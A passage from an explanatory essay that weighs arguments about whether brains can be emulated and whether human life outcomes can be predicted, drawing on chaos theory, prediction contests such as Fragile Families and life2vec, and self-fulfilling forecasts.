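Rapaport also notes that Landgrebe and Smith come close to defining a complex system as one that nobody can model well enough for reliable predictions. On that definition, premise 4 is automatically true, but in premise 5 they assume what they set out to prove. If they instead define a complex system by the seven marks, premise 5 is plausible, but they must argue for premise 4 by showing that no system with those marks can ever be modelled well enough. The textbook on complex systems that they rely on contradicts this by describing such systems as algorithmic.

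Simon also questions premise 5, because researchers disagree about how chaotic a healthy brain is, and it may instead operate near the border between order and chaos. He adds that computers can run systems with most of the seven marks. While a neural network is training, for example, its internal numbers keep changing, and small differences can lead it towards different end points. So even if intelligence depends on this kind of complexity, software may be able to have it.

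Premise 2 has become harder to defend since the book appeared. One expert in the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* points out that language models replicate some human behaviour without processing information as a brain does. GPT-6 Astra learned to win unfamiliar games, although it does not replicate a human nervous system. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that such systems are still not generally intelligent, but they would need to show that every other route must fail. Premise 2 is more plausible for a mechanistic model of the human psyche, which has to work as people do. Even such a model might describe memory or learning at a much higher level than neurons, as the Rescorla–Wagner model does.

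Landgrebe and Smith's second argument concerns the world outside the brain. They argue that people can cope with other complex systems, such as weather, markets and conversations, but that a machine can't without a model that nobody can build. Simon replies that people cope with hurricanes partly by using imperfect computer forecasts. Either imperfect models are enough for coping, in which case machines can have them, or people don't cope either. Rapaport similarly argues that self-driving cars need only have fewer serious accidents than human drivers.

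### One path and typical behaviour

Premise 3 can mean two things. Simon distinguishes between predicting where one particular hurricane will reach land and building a model that produces realistic hurricanes. The first task can be hopeless while the second is manageable, as a short equation shows:

x(next) = 4x(1 − x)

This is one version of the logistic map, which biologists have used as a simple model of an animal population. Here x is the population as a share of its largest possible size. If x starts at 0.2, the next three values are 0.64, 0.9216 and 0.2890. Suppose a forecaster measures the starting value as 0.200001, an error of one millionth.

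| Step | Start at 0.2 | Start at 0.200001 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.148 | 0.149 |
| 15 | 0.004 | 0.011 |
| 18 | 0.232 | 0.544 |
| 20 | 0.820 | 0.031 |

The forecast is good for ten steps but useless by the twentieth, when it predicts near-extinction for a population that is actually flourishing. A small error roughly doubles with each step on average, so measuring the starting population a thousand times more precisely would extend the forecast by only about ten steps (2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024).

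But in the long run, about 20 per cent of the values in each sequence are below 0.1 and about 20 per cent are above 0.9, and both sequences average 0.5. The same is true for nearly every starting value. So the forecaster can predict how often the population will crash, even without being able to predict its size at step 50.

This success depends on having the right rule. If the 4 in the equation becomes 3.83, x almost always settles into a cycle of three values, about 0.16, 0.50 and 0.96. This error of about 4 per cent in the rule changes the typical behaviour of x, whereas an error in the starting value changes only the path x takes. For a brain emulation, getting the settings of the neurons right may therefore matter more than capturing their exact state at the moment of the scan.

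Landgrebe and Smith can object that the logistic map has only one of their seven marks. Its rule never changes, whereas a brain's connections change as it learns, so what is typical of a person at twenty may not be typical at fifty. This is a real difficulty, because a model would have to include the processes that change the connections, and the worm and fly models leave most of these out. Simon grants that nobody has shown that a computer can reproduce the typical behaviour of a human brain. However, the argument from complexity doesn't show that this is impossible.

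### What a model of the psyche needs

Forecasting the day Martin will smoke his last cigarette means predicting the exact course of one life, and lives may be too unpredictable for that. Modelling how grief or addiction usually develops requires predicting only typical behaviour. A model of Martin himself has to be more specific and reproduce what is typical of him, such as how he reacts to a lecture about smoking, but it doesn't have to have the same thoughts as him at the same times.

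Sandberg and Bostrom set their standard for emulation at this middle level. They accept that a brain is probably chaotic and that a copy will drift from the original. But brains are also noisy, and Martin himself might have acted differently if a few neurons had fired at random. If the errors in the model are smaller than this noise, nobody could tell the copy's behaviour from something Martin might have done.

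People's stability from week to week suggests that such a standard makes sense. Park and colleagues' participants mostly gave the same survey answers two weeks later, so any chaos in their brains doesn't quickly change their opinions. Tiny events can still matter. In one experiment that Sandberg and Bostrom cite, stimulating individual neurons influenced subjects' decisions about what they sensed. If Martin is undecided about accepting a cigarette, an equally small disturbance might determine his choice, and two faithful copies of him could then lead different lives.

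### Whether an emulation would have a mind

Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish behaving like a particular person from being conscious and from being that same person, and they leave the last two to philosophers.

On one view, mental states depend on how the parts of a system interact, not on what the parts are made of, so a complete emulation of a brain would have a mind. David Chalmers supports this by imagining that surgeons replace someone's neurons one at a time with chips that do the same job. The person's behaviour never changes. If consciousness faded along the way, the person would still sincerely describe vivid colours while experiencing almost nothing, which Chalmers finds hard to believe. Rapaport argues that if something consists in processing information, as thinking does, an emulation of it can be the real thing. For instance, an emulated pocket calculator really does add.

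Opponents think a computer could simulate a brain without being conscious. John Searle, who devised the Chinese room, remarked that a simulated rainstorm leaves nobody wet. The neuroscientist Christof Koch defends a theory that consciousness depends on a machine's physical structure. Under this theory, an ordinary computer would have almost no consciousness, even if it perfectly emulated a human brain.

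If an emulation can suffer, subjecting it to painful experiments or deleting it could wrong it as it would wrong a person or an animal. If it can't, experimenting on it could spare many laboratory animals. In 2014 Sandberg proposed that researchers assume an emulation has the same mental properties as the original until they have good reason to think otherwise, which would give an emulated mouse the protections of a real one. One drawback is that someone could make a million copies of an emulated person in an afternoon, and each would have a claim to protection. Asking an emulation whether it was conscious wouldn't settle the question, because a faithful copy of Martin would say yes either way.

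## How far human lives can be predicted

People's lives depend on other people, illness and luck as well as on their own psychology. Even from a perfect copy of a man's brain, you could not predict that his employer will make him redundant next spring. Researchers have therefore tested how well anyone can forecast life outcomes such as whether a child will do well at school, a family will lose its home or a couple will have a baby.

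### One hundred and sixty teams

The Fragile Families study follows thousands of children born in large American cities around 2000, many of them to unmarried parents. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, used it to run a contest. They gave each team 12,942 pieces of information about each of 4,242 families, which social scientists had gathered between the child's birth and ninth birthday. The information came from interviews with parents, teachers and the children themselves, and from tests and home visits. For half of the families, the teams also learned what had happened by the time the child was 15. They had to predict six outcomes for the rest:

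- the child's average grade at school;
- the child's grit, or perseverance;
- whether the family was evicted;
- how much material hardship the family suffered, such as hunger or unpaid bills;
- whether the child's main carer was laid off;
- whether the carer took part in job training.

The organisers scored each set of forecasts by how much better it was than predicting the average for everyone:

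R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors of the forecasts) / (sum of squared errors when predicting the average)

A perfect forecast has an R² of 1, and one no better than predicting the average has an R² of 0. The best scores among the 160 teams were about 0.2 for grades and hardship and about 0.05 for each of the other four outcomes. An R² of 0.2 means the typical error is only about 11 per cent smaller than it would be from predicting the average (√0.8 ≈ 0.89).

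The organisers also tried a simple regression with four variables. Three described the mother at the child's birth (her race or ethnicity, marital status and education), and the fourth was the same outcome, or something close to it, measured when the child was nine. The best teams did only slightly better than this regression, and many did worse. The teams used very different methods, but their forecasts were closer to one another than to what actually happened, and they tended to make errors on the same families.

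### Bella, Charles, Lola and Hennessey

For *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 of the families to find out why the forecasts failed. They deliberately included many children whose grades, on a scale from 1 to 4, were far above or below the best team's forecast.

Bella had a happy childhood, with two parents in steady work. Then her father died unexpectedly, her mother became depressed, and Bella began to struggle at school. Charles attended an online school and usually did well, but in the term the forecast covered, he worked in the basement, where he played video games. He reported a grade point average of 1.75, against a forecast of 3.15. Lola did better than expected, with 3.75 against a forecast of 3.04. When she was small, an elderly neighbour got her ready for school every morning, but the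 survey had no question about neighbours like that. At nine, Hennessey said in the survey that she was "not very close" to her mother. That was the lowest answer available, but they fought, and her mother sometimes threw her out of the house. Her average was 1.25, against a forecast of 2.71.

Such explanations are easier to find once the outcome is known. Many children lose a father and keep their grades up, so knowing about the death would have improved forecasts for bereaved children on average without guaranteeing an accurate one for Bella. To limit hindsight bias, the researcher who led each interview did not know the child's grades. The researchers also didn't find a few missing questions that would have greatly improved the forecasts overall, because different things had mattered in different families.

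### Which errors more data can reduce

Lundberg and colleagues divide the average squared error of a forecast into two parts:

E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f(X) − E[Y | X])²]

X is everything the forecaster knows about a person, f(X) is the forecast, and Y is what happens. The first part of the forecast's error is how much outcomes vary among people with identical records. The second is how far the forecast is from those people's true average outcome.

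Suppose four girls have identical records at age nine and later have grade averages of 2.0, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.0. These averages have a mean of 3.0 and a variance of 0.625. A model that predicts 3.2 for all four has an average squared error of 0.665. Training on more girls or using a better method could move the prediction to 3.0, but this would reduce the error by only 0.04. Now suppose the two girls with higher grades had a helpful neighbour and the other two didn't. A model given this information could predict 3.75 for the first pair and 2.25 for the second, reducing the average squared error to 0.0625.

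| Source of error | Example | What could reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or coarse information | Lola's neighbour, Hennessey's mother | More questions, or better ones |
| Too few cases | Thousands of families but nearly 13,000 variables | More people |
| A poor model | A straight line through a curved relationship | Better methods, sometimes with more computing power |
| Chance events | The death of Bella's father | Forecasting a shorter time ahead |
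| Change in the person | A timid nine-year-old who is reckless at 15 | Records of how others changed, if the change follows a pattern, and otherwise fresh information |

Computing power therefore helps mainly with the model. More data can mean more people or more facts about each person, and more facts can make learning harder. If each of the 12,942 variables were a yes-or-no question, there would be 2<sup>12,942</sup> possible records, far more than the number of people who have ever lived. A forecaster would almost never see two children with identical records. Even with 1,000 variables, a model that allowed each pair to interact would have 500,500 numbers to estimate.

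The six outcomes in the contest might also have been unusually hard to predict. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes* (2026), Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues tested this by predicting 484 outcomes from the same study, training up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31 per cent of outcomes the chosen model did no better than predicting the average. Its R² was typically only 0.01 higher than that of a regression with a single variable.

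Some outcomes were much easier to predict, including whether the child's biological parents were married to each other (0.63), the child's height (0.62) and household income (0.53), all of which tend to persist. A model given only the child's sex and height ranking at age nine predicted height as well as the best complex model. Outcomes about parents were easier to predict (a median of 0.11) than those about the children (0.02), perhaps because adults' lives are more settled.

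Random slips in people's answers also limit any forecast, as test-retest consistency shows, but they can't be the main problem here. Combining several answers into one scale cancels out many of the slips, and the median for such scales was still only 0.06. A more serious possibility is that Cantrell and colleagues used too few families, only 2,121. Researchers can test this with government records on whole populations.

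### Danish lives as sentences

*Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives* (Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues, 2024) draws on Danish registers with day-by-day records on about six million people. It presents life2vec, a network that has the same basic design as a language model but processes life events instead of text.

The researchers turned each record into a short "sentence" in an artificial language of about 2,000 words. A month's pay might become four words, giving the job, the industry, the town and which of 100 income levels the pay fell into. A hospital visit became a diagnosis and a word or two about the admission. Each sentence also included the date and the person's age. They represented a life as a series of these sentences in date order.

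The network first learned to fill in missing words and detect when events were in the wrong order. By the end, it had arranged the 100 income levels from lowest to highest, although they had started as arbitrary symbols. The researchers then trained it to use records from 2008 to 2015 to predict which people aged 35 to 65 would die in the following four years.

The model scored 0.41 on a version of the Matthews correlation coefficient, on which guessing scores 0 and a perfect forecast scores 1. This was 11 per cent better than the alternatives the researchers tried, which included life tables and other kinds of network. In a preprint of the study, Savcisens and colleagues (2023) looked at five people who had died although the model had given them a very low risk of death. Two had died in accidents, two of cancer and one of a heart attack. Records of jobs and hospital visits may contain no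 warning of such deaths.

Life2vec also became known for an accuracy of 78.8 per cent, which is easy to misread. The researchers measured it on a balanced sample, in which half of the people had died, so guessing would score 50 per cent. They balanced the sample because more than 95 per cent of the people in this age group survived, and a program that predicted survival for everyone would have been over 95 per cent accurate across the whole group.

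Deaths are rare outside the sample. Suppose 3,000 out of 100,000 people die within four years, and the model correctly classifies 78.8 per cent of those who die and the same share of those who live. It will flag 2,364 people who die and 20,564 who live. Someone it flags therefore has about a 10 per cent chance of dying, roughly three times the average risk. That could be useful to a health service planning check-ups, but the person learns little from it. Christina Silcox, a health policy researcher at Duke University, said in Scientific American's *Can this AI Tool Predict Your Death?* that she would not quit her job based on such a prediction.

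The team also used life2vec to predict how 9,794 people had answered four questions about extraversion, such as whether they often speak on behalf of a group. In the preprint, life2vec predicted the answers to all four better than an older kind of network did, but the difference was reliable on only two.

### Births in the Netherlands

*Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a Dutch contest that compared this approach with simpler ones. In the contest, 147 researchers predicted which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. Some used a survey that included 1,382 people whose outcomes were known. Others used official records on nearly six million people, with some records going back to the mid-1990s.

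The organisers scored the forecasts by F1, which combines precision (P, the share of predicted parents who had a child) and recall (R, the share of actual parents the model found):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The best model for the official records was a collection of decision trees, a long-established method. It had a precision of 55 per cent and a recall of 64 per cent, for an F1 of 0.59. Two other models, a network based on life2vec and a language model fine-tuned on life histories written as text, each scored 0.57. The five best models all missed the same 21 per cent of the people who had a child, and combining models did not help.

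The best survey model scored 0.76. Part of its lead came from the higher share of people in the survey who had children, but it still scored 0.63 when the shares were equal. The survey had an advantage because it asked people whether and when they intended to have a child. A regression using only that question scored 0.64, and most of the teams' survey models did no better.

Data on more people would not have helped much, since with the official records the gains were marginal beyond about 100,000 people. Adding the forecasts from these records to the survey model raised its score from 0.63 to 0.68 among people who had both survey data and official records.

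Sivak and colleagues also estimated how well a forecaster who knew everyone's intentions could predict births. In their simulation, everyone acts on a fixed intention, and chance determines when couples conceive, whether a pregnancy lasts and whether contraception fails. For example, a couple with a 5 per cent chance of conceiving each month has a one in four chance of not having conceived after 27 months, the latest that conception can lead to a full-term birth within three years (0.95<sup>27</sup> ≈ 0.25). They estimated the highest possible F1 for the survey at between 0.86 and 0.94, depending on how many births result from failed contraception.

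The simulation leaves out other kinds of chance, such as couples separating or losing their jobs, so the real limit may be lower. It may also be higher, because genetic or medical data could reveal who is likely to conceive quickly. *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* (2024) argues more generally that some error researchers call irreducible disappears as data and methods improve.

### Language models and the next event

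*LifeSentence* (2026) describes a newer language model that has done better on a different task. The model was trained on surveys that follow the same people for years. Given someone's history up to a random point, it predicts the next event and the age at which it happens. It got both right 35.3 per cent of the time, more than twice as often as the next-best model. When it got the event right, its predicted age was off by 1.15 years on average. It was least accurate for people in their twenties, when many events happen close together.

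This is an improvement, but it doesn't show that language models can now predict the outcomes that teams in the earlier contests failed to predict. The next event in a person's life often comes soon, and some events, such as finishing school, happen at similar ages for most people. But whether a nine-year-old will be struggling at 15 depends on six years of events that haven't happened yet. In the Dutch contest, where a language model and decision trees predicted the same outcome for the same people, the language model did slightly worse. That contest took place in 2024 under tight limits on computing and data access, so a current model might do better than the trees. Since the best methods all scored about the same, better information about people's intentions and health would probably help more than a better model.

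### When people hear the forecast

The families in these contests never saw the forecasts about them. If they had, they might have acted differently. If a school learns from a forecast that a child is likely to fail, it may give her a tutor, and that help may make the forecast wrong.

The philosopher Michael Scriven argued in 1965 that some human choices are unpredictable in principle for a related reason. Suppose Ann wants to predict whether Tom will take the lift or the stairs, and Tom wants above all to prove her wrong. If she tells him her prediction, he will do the opposite. Scriven argued that keeping it secret might not help, because if Tom has the same facts, the same theory of his behaviour and enough time, he can work out her prediction and defy it.

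David Lewis and Jane Richardson replied in 1966 that Ann and Tom can't both have enough time. To predict Tom, Ann has to work through his calculations, which include his attempt to work through hers, so each needs to calculate further than the other. Tom could escape any particular Ann if he were fast enough, but a faster Ann could still predict him, so Scriven's argument doesn't show that anyone's choices are unpredictable to everyone. In practice, no one could reproduce in their head the calculations of a model with billions of parameters, so the argument doesn't apply to a secret forecast by such a model.

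A published forecast can come true even if people react to it. The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani proved this in 1954 for cases where the forecaster knows how people will react and a small change in the forecast never causes a sudden jump in the result.

Suppose 60 per cent of voters would turn out at an election if nobody published a forecast. When there is a forecast, some people stay at home if they expect a high turnout, because they think their vote will matter less. If F is the published forecast, the turnout T is:

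T = 0.8 − 0.5F

Publishing the secret forecast of 60 per cent would reduce turnout to 50 per cent. Publishing 50 per cent instead would produce a turnout of 55. To find a forecast that comes true, the forecaster sets T equal to F:

F = 0.8 − 0.5F, so F = 0.8 / 1.5 ≈ 0.533

If a forecaster publishes a turnout forecast of 53.3 per cent and 53.3 per cent of people then vote, the forecast is a fixed point, a value that people's reaction leaves unchanged. When the forecast is a single percentage and turnout changes smoothly with it, a fixed point always exists. A forecast of 0 can't be too high and a forecast of 100 can't be too low, so some forecast from 0 to 100 must be exactly right.

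A sudden jump in how people react to a forecast can remove the fixed point. Suppose turnout is 70 per cent after any forecast below 60, and 40 per cent after any other forecast. Every published forecast is then wrong. Tom's reaction has no fixed point either, since he takes the stairs if Ann says "lift" and the lift if she says "stairs". Other reactions have several fixed points. If people rush to withdraw their savings only when they expect others to do so, a forecast of calm and a forecast of panic can both come true, so the forecaster partly chooses what happens.

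Grunberg and Modigliani proved that a correct forecast exists even when people react to it, but the forecaster has to know how they will react to find it. A model trained on data from people who never saw forecasts about themselves would have little evidence of how they would respond to one.

### Lives and the psyche

A model of Bella's mind would predict her likely response to a given situation. To forecast her grades six years ahead, it would also need to know what situations she would face, and when she was nine, nobody knew that her father would die. The model could therefore be right about how Bella grieves and still be wrong about her grades. The models in these contests learned patterns in surveys and official records and were not built to represent how people think. For both reasons, their low scores are weak evidence against a mechanistic model of the psyche, which nobody has tested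 in this way.

The scores are evidence against the stronger claim that enough data about people will make their lives predictable. Adding data on more people soon stopped improving the predictions, and so did changing the method.

Some of the missing information was psychological, though. When Sivak and colleagues removed the question about intentions from two of the survey models, the models became much less accurate, because nothing else in years of answers about work, health, personality and relationships could replace it. A good model of human psychology might have inferred from those answers who wanted a child. These models may have had too little to learn from, with data on only about a thousand people. But like the digital twins, they did much better when people had already answered a closely related question.

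A defender of a model of the psyche can't blame every wrong forecast on outside events. Researchers could test whether such events explain the errors by giving the model information about each important event as it happened. For example, they could enter that Bella's father had died and her mother was depressed, then have the model predict her grades for the next term. Her teachers could use the same facts to make their own prediction. If the teachers did clearly better across many such children, the model would be missing something about people that the teachers can see.
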